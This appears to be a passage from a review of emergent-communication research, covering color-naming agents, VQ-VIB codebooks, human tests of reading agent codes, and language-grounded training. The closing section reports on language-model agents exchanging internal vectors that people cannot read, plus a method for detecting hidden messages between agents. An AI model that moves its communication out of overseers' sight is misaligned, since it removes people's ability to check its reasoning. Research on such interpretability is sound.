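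The agents kept their codes simple even when this somewhat reduced their success at the task. With one setting, the best team used 2.68 bits and succeeded 98.8% of the time, although a code of 3.75 bits would have allowed perfect scores. Chaabouni and colleagues attributed this simplicity to the discrete channel, because the codes became more complex and eventually inefficient as they let messages become more continuous. With the 2022 objective, a designer can instead vary complexity by adjusting one weight, without changing the game.

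An efficient color naming system isn't necessarily similar to a human one, though. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial naming systems by placing category centers at random. These tended to be more efficient than the human languages, yet 38% had a dissimilarity of at least 0.29 from every language in the survey. Being near the efficiency limit therefore doesn't by itself explain the 2022 agents' score of 0.16.

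Carlsson and colleagues also pointed out that Tucker's agents had trained on an objective based on the Information Bottleneck, and looked for a method that did not use one. In their simulations, each generation of agents learned color names from the previous one, played a naming game, and passed the revised names on. The resulting naming systems were efficient, and closer to human languages than the random systems were. Real languages might have become efficient in this way, without anyone weighing the bits in a message against how well it is understood.

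### From colors to photographs

Colors are an easy case because each input is just three numbers, on a scale that matches human perception. *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, a 2024 conference paper by Gualdoni, Tucker, Levy and Zaslavsky, tested the objective on ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs. In each photograph, about 36 English speakers had freely named one object. The agents saw two objects from the same photograph, often similar ones such as two baseball players, and the speaker had to indicate one of them. The agents had up to 3,000 tokens and never saw the English names.

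The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights. They then compared the agents' names with English names on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst.

| Weights | Mismatch with English | Difference from English in number of words | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility alone | 0.84 | 559 | 95% |
| Informativeness alone | 0.60 | 1,687 | 83% |
| Complexity alone | 0.99 | 381 | 58% |
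| Best mix | 0.55 | 22 | 72% |

The best mix gave 0.98 of the weight to informativeness, 0.015 to simplicity and 0.005 to utility. The three terms have different units, so the weights don't directly show how much each one matters. Informativeness alone brought the mismatch down to 0.60. Adding the other two terms lowered it only slightly further, but brought the vocabulary close to the size of English's.

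The match was much weaker than for colors, and the most English-like agents were less accurate, choosing correctly 72% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on utility alone. Gualdoni and colleagues acknowledge that even their best agents were not fully aligned with English speakers. On typical examples of each category the mismatch fell to 0.45, which suggests that many disagreements involved unusual objects. The researchers also identified the best weights by comparing the results with English, so a designer without such data would not know which weights to use.

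Tucker and colleagues used the same photographs to test whether agents could communicate about unfamiliar things. They trained agents on images whose names were in a random 20% of the 442 most common, and tested them on images that nobody had given any of those names. Putting more weight on informativeness improved accuracy for every type of speaker. When VQ-VIB speakers could combine four codebook vectors in a message, the listener picked the right image out of 32 about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as with one-hot or prototype speakers.

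The distances between VQ-VIB tokens best matched those between English word embeddings when the messages were about as informative as English names. The match got worse when the messages were more informative than that.

### Why reconstruction favors consistent meanings

A proof by Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, helps explain why the informativeness term matters so much. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. They compare the goal of reconstructing the input with the goal of picking it out from a set of candidates.

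If the listener is ideal, the best code for reconstructing inputs minimizes Σ P(m) × Var(x | m), the average spread of the inputs that share a message m. The best code for picking the target out of two candidates minimizes Σ P(m)², which depends only on how often the speaker uses each message.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, all equally likely, and the speaker has two messages. One code groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11. Another groups 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. Both use each message half the time, so Σ P(m)² is 0.5 for both, and a listener that knows the code picks the target equally often. But the average spread within a message is 0.25 for the first code and 25.25 for the second, the same as the spread of all four numbers together. Scoring reconstruction therefore strongly favors the first code, while scoring how often the listener picks the target favors neither.

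In experiments with images of simple shapes, agents trained on reconstruction used messages more consistently: inputs that shared a message varied 48% less than if the researchers had assigned the same messages at random. The reduction was only 18% for agents trained to pick out the target, but they picked it correctly from 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the reconstruction agents. Real networks therefore tend to develop consistent meanings even when the task doesn't require them, but far less than when they train on reconstruction.

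The informativeness term in VQ-VIB is the same kind of squared reconstruction error, so it pushes agents toward consistent meanings, which the color game's own reward may not do. The proof assumes that distance between inputs reflects how similar they are in meaning, which is reasonable for CIELAB colors but less certain for photographs. Consistent meanings can also be much finer-grained than human ones, as they were when Gualdoni's agents trained on informativeness alone.

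### Later uses of the objective

Several later projects use parts of the same approach for engineering purposes. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) uses a reconstruction error and the same penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian to train agents that share maps. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) keeps the information that predicts reward and discards the rest. Its messages therefore depend on the task, whereas Tucker's informativeness term was meant to make messages useful beyond the task.

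*SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the complexity penalty to agents that manage a mobile network. One agent observes what a phone user is doing, such as gaming or streaming video, and tells another what resources the connection needs. Together with a filter that drops less important parts of the message, the penalty helped the agents reach about 96% accuracy at 250 bits per second, while an earlier method needed 750 bits per second to reach its peak of about 76%. The training has no reconstruction term, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare the messages with human language.

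## Tests of whether people can understand the messages

Even when agents' words divide up colors much as human words do, a person may not know what a given message means. In their 2021 paper, Tucker and colleagues tested understanding directly by having agents interpret descriptions that people had written and having people interpret agents' tokens.

### Agents interpreting people's descriptions

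Both tests were reference games with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The listener had to pick the speaker's image from two images of different classes. A correct choice scored 1. A wrong choice scored 0.75 if both images showed animals, such as a cat and a dog, or both showed vehicles, and 0 otherwise.

To give people and agents a common vocabulary, Tucker and colleagues fixed these prototype agents' token positions instead of letting the agents learn them. They used a pretrained language model to turn phrases containing the class names into lists of 768 numbers, then compressed each list to three numbers, which set a token's position. They also added 100 labeled examples to the training, each pairing an image with the right token. Each team trained without one animal class and one vehicle class. The researchers trained five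 teams for each of the 24 possible pairs (6 animals × 4 vehicles), or 120 teams in total.

For the human messages, 51 online workers wrote 1,257 usable descriptions. These included synonyms such as "puppy" and features such as "furry". The same language model turned each description into three numbers for the listener. The table shows the share of correct choices, first for familiar classes and then for withheld ones. A listener that guessed would be correct 50% of the time.

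| Source of the message | Prototype | Continuous (any three numbers) | One-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human description | 70% / 56% | 73% / 53% | not possible |
| Class name | 93% / 58% | 91% / 55% | 96% / 50% |
| The team's own speaker | 93% / 66% | 91% / 68% | 96% / 69% |

Prototype listeners did fairly well on descriptions of familiar things, although they had trained with only a few fixed tokens. On withheld classes they beat the continuous listeners by more than the standard errors (0.6 points each) would easily explain, but their 56% accuracy was only six points above chance. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers drew each description at random from those for the whole class, so a listener might see a brown dog and receive the words "small, white".

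One-hot listeners can't receive a description, because it doesn't correspond to any of their tokens. But they did slightly better than prototype listeners on withheld classes when their own speaker chose the message. The speaker probably sent the token of a familiar class that looked similar, such as "truck" for a ship, a strategy that works with any kind of token. Giving tokens meaningful positions helped only when the message came from outside the speaker-listener team.

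The class names also conveyed little beyond the broad category. When the researchers replaced them with "animal" and "vehicle", prototype listeners chose correctly 60% of the time on withheld classes, compared with 58% for the actual names. Listeners in this test always chose between an animal and a vehicle, so they needed to know only the category.

The researchers also trained prototype teams without noise and with equal penalties for all mistakes. These teams understood descriptions of withheld classes 53% of the time, down from 56%. Teams trained with noise but equal penalties understood descriptions of familiar classes 76% of the time, up from 70%. Rewarding agents for grouping similar things seems to help them a little with new things but blur distinctions among known ones, much as noise did in the 9-points task.

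### People interpreting agents' tokens

For the test in the other direction, prototype agents trained on all ten classes and learned their own token positions. Each token was a pair of numbers, which could be plotted as a point on a flat map. Participants saw a map with eight blue dots, each labeled with a class name, and one unlabeled red dot, and chose which of two photographs the red dot referred to. The photographs showed the two classes missing from the map, always one animal and one vehicle. If the red dot lay between "cat" and "deer", for example, the sensible choice was a horse rather than a ship.

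After the researchers removed extremely fast and slow answers, they had 2,093 responses from 253 workers. They tested five separately trained models and, for comparison, a map of the language model's positions for the class names.

| Map | Responses | Workers | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 294 | 36 | 49% |
| Model 2 | 301 | 47 | 76% |
| Model 3 | 296 | 39 | 70% |
| Model 4 | 300 | 38 | 79% |
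| Model 5 | 305 | 38 | 74% |
| Language model | 597 | 55 | 66% |

Participants averaged 70% across the five models, with a standard error of 5 points, which is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. There was no one-hot group, but readers of one-hot tokens could only have guessed. These participants had to work out a token's meaning from its position, whereas Lazaridou's had seen an English word for each symbol.

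The comparison with the language model is much less convincing. Tucker and colleagues reported a p-value of .073, which they called marginally significant. Their test treated every response as independent, although each worker gave about eight responses and the models differed a lot from one another. With that much variation, an average of 70% across five models is hard to distinguish from a true average of 66%. The language model's map was also a fairly weak baseline, since it reduced 768 numbers to two without using any information about the game.

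Participants did no better than chance with Model 1. Tucker and colleagues found that it had never reached a high reward in training and had not separated animal tokens from vehicle tokens. They treated it as an outlier and attributed its failure to how unstable reinforcement learning can be. Participants averaged 75% with the other four models, and without Model 1 the p-value for the comparison with the language model drops below .0001. A designer would notice the low reward and retrain the model before anyone used it. Leaving it out is therefore reasonable for judging how readable a successful model is, but less so for judging how reliably the method works, because one run in five failed.

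The participants' task was also quite simple. They only had to tell an animal from a vehicle, not a horse from a frog, and the reward had already encouraged the agents to group images that way. The agents also didn't invent the ten categories. According to the paper's appendix, agents struggled to learn a code without help, so the researchers added a training term that pushed the speaker to use a separate token for each class, which left only the tokens' positions to emerge. The experiment therefore shows that people can read a coarse grouping from a map when most of its tokens already have labels.

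### Learning a code by using it

A person who joins a team may not have a labeled map. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022, without Shah) tested whether people could learn a code through practice. In its game, a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who sends one token to help. Trained agents divided the grid into patches and used nine prototype tokens for them. Tokens for nearby patches tended to be close together, with an r² of about 0.5.

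The researchers recruited 106 people and kept the 76 who finished and passed an attention check. Each played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Half used prototype tokens and half used one-hot tokens. Both groups saw numbered dots in the same arrangement, but the researchers shuffled the one-hot tokens among the dots, so the position of a one-hot token gave no clue to locations. Neither group knew at the start what any token meant.

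Teams found the child in 12.74 steps on average with prototype tokens and 13.64 with one-hot tokens (p = .017). Most of the gain came when the person played the child and sent the token, with averages of 13.09 and 14.54 steps. When the person played the parent and had to read the token, the difference was not significant; the reported averages imply about 12.4 and 12.7 steps.

The experiment gives good evidence that learned positions help people write in an agent code, but little evidence that they help people read one. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who gets an unhelpful message keeps exploring, while an agent follows the message anyway. If so, people's ability to recover from a misreading could have hidden some of the benefit. Participants chose tokens faster with practice, especially prototype tokens, but the number of steps their teams needed did not visibly fall.

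A second experiment tested how often agents should speak. Each of 126 participants drove a car through a junction where agents controlled all the other cars. Participants could not see those cars and could only go or brake. They got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when agents sent messages at every step, 80.1% when agents could speak about half the time, and 79.1% when agents could speak about 30% of the time (p = .026 across the three groups). Participants decided fastest when agents could speak about half the time, taking 0.98 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 seconds with constant messages and 1.16 seconds when agents could speak about 30% of the time.

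Software decoded the messages for these participants and drew warning triangles where another car might be, so they didn't read any tokens themselves. The software had to show probabilities because the agents often used one token for several places on the road. The result is useful for designing a display, but it isn't evidence of whether people understand the code behind it.

### How much detail people can use

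Tucker and Shah's 2022 method lets a designer adjust the complexity of a code, which raises the question of what level suits a human partner. In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) paired VQ-VIB listeners with simulated English speakers and translated between English and the agents' code. Teams did better as the code became more complex, but only until it reached the complexity of English. This is probably because an English speaker doesn't supply the extra detail. For example, if the agents have five tokens for different kinds of dog, a translator given only "dog" has to guess among them. No people took part in this workshop study, so it is evidence about how well two vocabularies match, not about human understanding.

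In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023), Peng, Tucker, Shah and colleagues asked people to choose a level of detail. They studied the codes, or representations, that a single network uses internally to sort images, not messages between agents. The study is still relevant because the network stored its representations in a codebook like VQ-VIB's, and a decoder could turn each codebook vector into a picture.

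They used a variant called VQ-VIB-C. Instead of drawing a random point and taking the nearest codebook vector, it computes a single point h and picks vector ζⱼ with a probability that falls with distance:

P(ζⱼ | h) ∝ exp(−‖h − ζⱼ‖²)

With two vectors at squared distances of 0.5 and 1.5, the network picks the nearer one 73% of the time. Because these probabilities are explicit, the training loss can penalize the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness, instead of complexity.

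In Peng and colleagues' tests on images of clothing, raising the entropy penalty made the network use fewer vectors, each for a broader category such as "tops". When they raised the complexity penalty in the original VQ-VIB, the network kept using many vectors but chose among them more randomly, so each picture became a blur of different garments. Raising either penalty reduces mutual information, but only the entropy penalty produced a smaller set of recognizable items.

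Eighty participants, in four groups of 20, then chose among four saved versions of a network. Their main task was to find the best one for sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other items, which needed an intermediate level of detail. Of those who saw pictures from VQ-VIB-C, 55% chose correctly. In the other three groups, who saw pictures from the original VQ-VIB or a plot of reconstruction error for either method, 10% did, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

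The instructions helped participants a lot by telling them to prefer the version with the fewest representations that still separated the categories, and by giving worked examples. To apply this rule, participants had to recognize clothes in the pictures. The 55% figure represents 11 people in a group of 20. In principle, the same display could serve as a picture dictionary for agents' messages, but Peng and colleagues did not test that. The failure of the original VQ-VIB's pictures also suggests that lowering complexity alone doesn't make a codebook easier to read.

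### Training messages to match human language

The main alternative is to train agents from the start to send messages that correspond to human sentences. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, by Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), does this with a method called LangGround. Three of them, Huao Li, Michael Lewis and Katia Sycara, also worked on the 2021 paper.

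They first had large language models play the team's task through a text interface, and recorded what the models said in each situation. They then trained much smaller agents on the same task, with messages of 256 numbers and the combined loss

L = L_RL + λ × Σ [1 − cos(c, c_h)]

L_RL is the usual loss from the task reward, c is the agent's message, and c_h is the word embedding of the sentence a language model generated in the same situation. The cosine is 1 when c and c_h point in the same direction, so the second term pulls each message toward the embedding of that sentence. To read a message, a person finds the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest, for example "moving down from (0, 3)".

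Li and colleagues compared LangGround with Tucker and Shah's two methods, prototypes and VQ-VIB, on a predator–prey game and a simulated search-and-rescue mission. LangGround teams finished faster than the other teams in every setting. The researchers assumed, without measuring, that the other teams' messages matched human sentences only at chance level, because nothing in those teams' training had tied messages to English.

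They also paired two trained agents with one language-model agent that the trained agents had never encountered. The table gives the average number of steps over 24 rounds; fewer steps are better.

| Messages of the two trained agents | Predator–prey, wider view | Predator–prey, narrower view | Search and rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Trained to reconstruct observations | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
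| None | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround did best in the two easier tasks but not in search and rescue, and results varied widely from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a trade-off in hard tasks, where the reward pushes messages toward whatever helps the team and away from ordinary language. The language model stood in for a human teammate, so this study doesn't show that people can work with the agents either.

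With this method, a reader gets a whole sentence instead of an unlabeled point, but someone has to provide sentences for most of the situations the agents will meet. When Li and colleagues provided them for 75% of situations, messages in the remaining situations had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the right sentence. At 50% coverage, the average fell to 0.30.

A fluent sentence can also be wrong. In a test with prey in unfamiliar places, the example message for prey at (1, 1) gave its location as (1, 0). Readers know that the meaning of an unlabeled dot is uncertain, but they couldn't detect this error from the sentence alone. The message itself is a list of 256 numbers that only roughly matches the sentence, so other agents may be acting on information that the sentence leaves out.

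Later projects vary the same idea. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they observe and to interpret such descriptions. These agents outperformed agents that invented their own code, and they adapted better to new partners. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) focused on how agents interpret messages, as Tucker's test with human descriptions had. They compressed free-form messages into short lists of numbers, and their agents could interpret phrasings they had not seen in training.

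*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its agents learn a set of discrete symbols, and the training uses text from a language model to align those symbols with human concepts. The Information Bottleneck sets the balance between goals. Du, Wu and colleagues describe a conflict among task performance, efficiency and interpretability, and report improvements on all three.

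Translating a code after the agents have learned it avoids restricting them during training. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), whose team did not include Roger Levy, did this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* without paired examples of messages and English. Codes were easier to translate when the agents had learned them on more varied material.

### Text and vectors between language models

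Agents built on large language models can already write to each other in English, so their designers can choose whether to give up readable messages for efficiency. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one model passes its internal vectors directly to another, and a small trained adapter helps the receiving model use them.

Vectors are attractive because, according to *Beyond tokens*, they can hold a thousand to ten thousand times as much information as a text token, which carries about 15 bits. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, although that is an upper limit and not a measure of useful content. Vectors also avoid the padding and ambiguity of ordinary prose, but people can't read them without extra tools.

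Researchers can test whether such a vector affects the answer without knowing what it means. The method in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) replaces the sender's message while leaving the receiver's context unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the message. This can show that agents are communicating, but not what their messages mean.

Many designers now combine text and vectors. *HyLaT* (2026) compares a mixed system with versions trained on the same data that use only text, or only vectors until the final round. According to *Beyond tokens*, designers usually keep text for final answers and justifications, which people need to check, and use vectors for the intermediate exchanges. People can then read the agents' conclusions but not the messages they exchanged to reach them.
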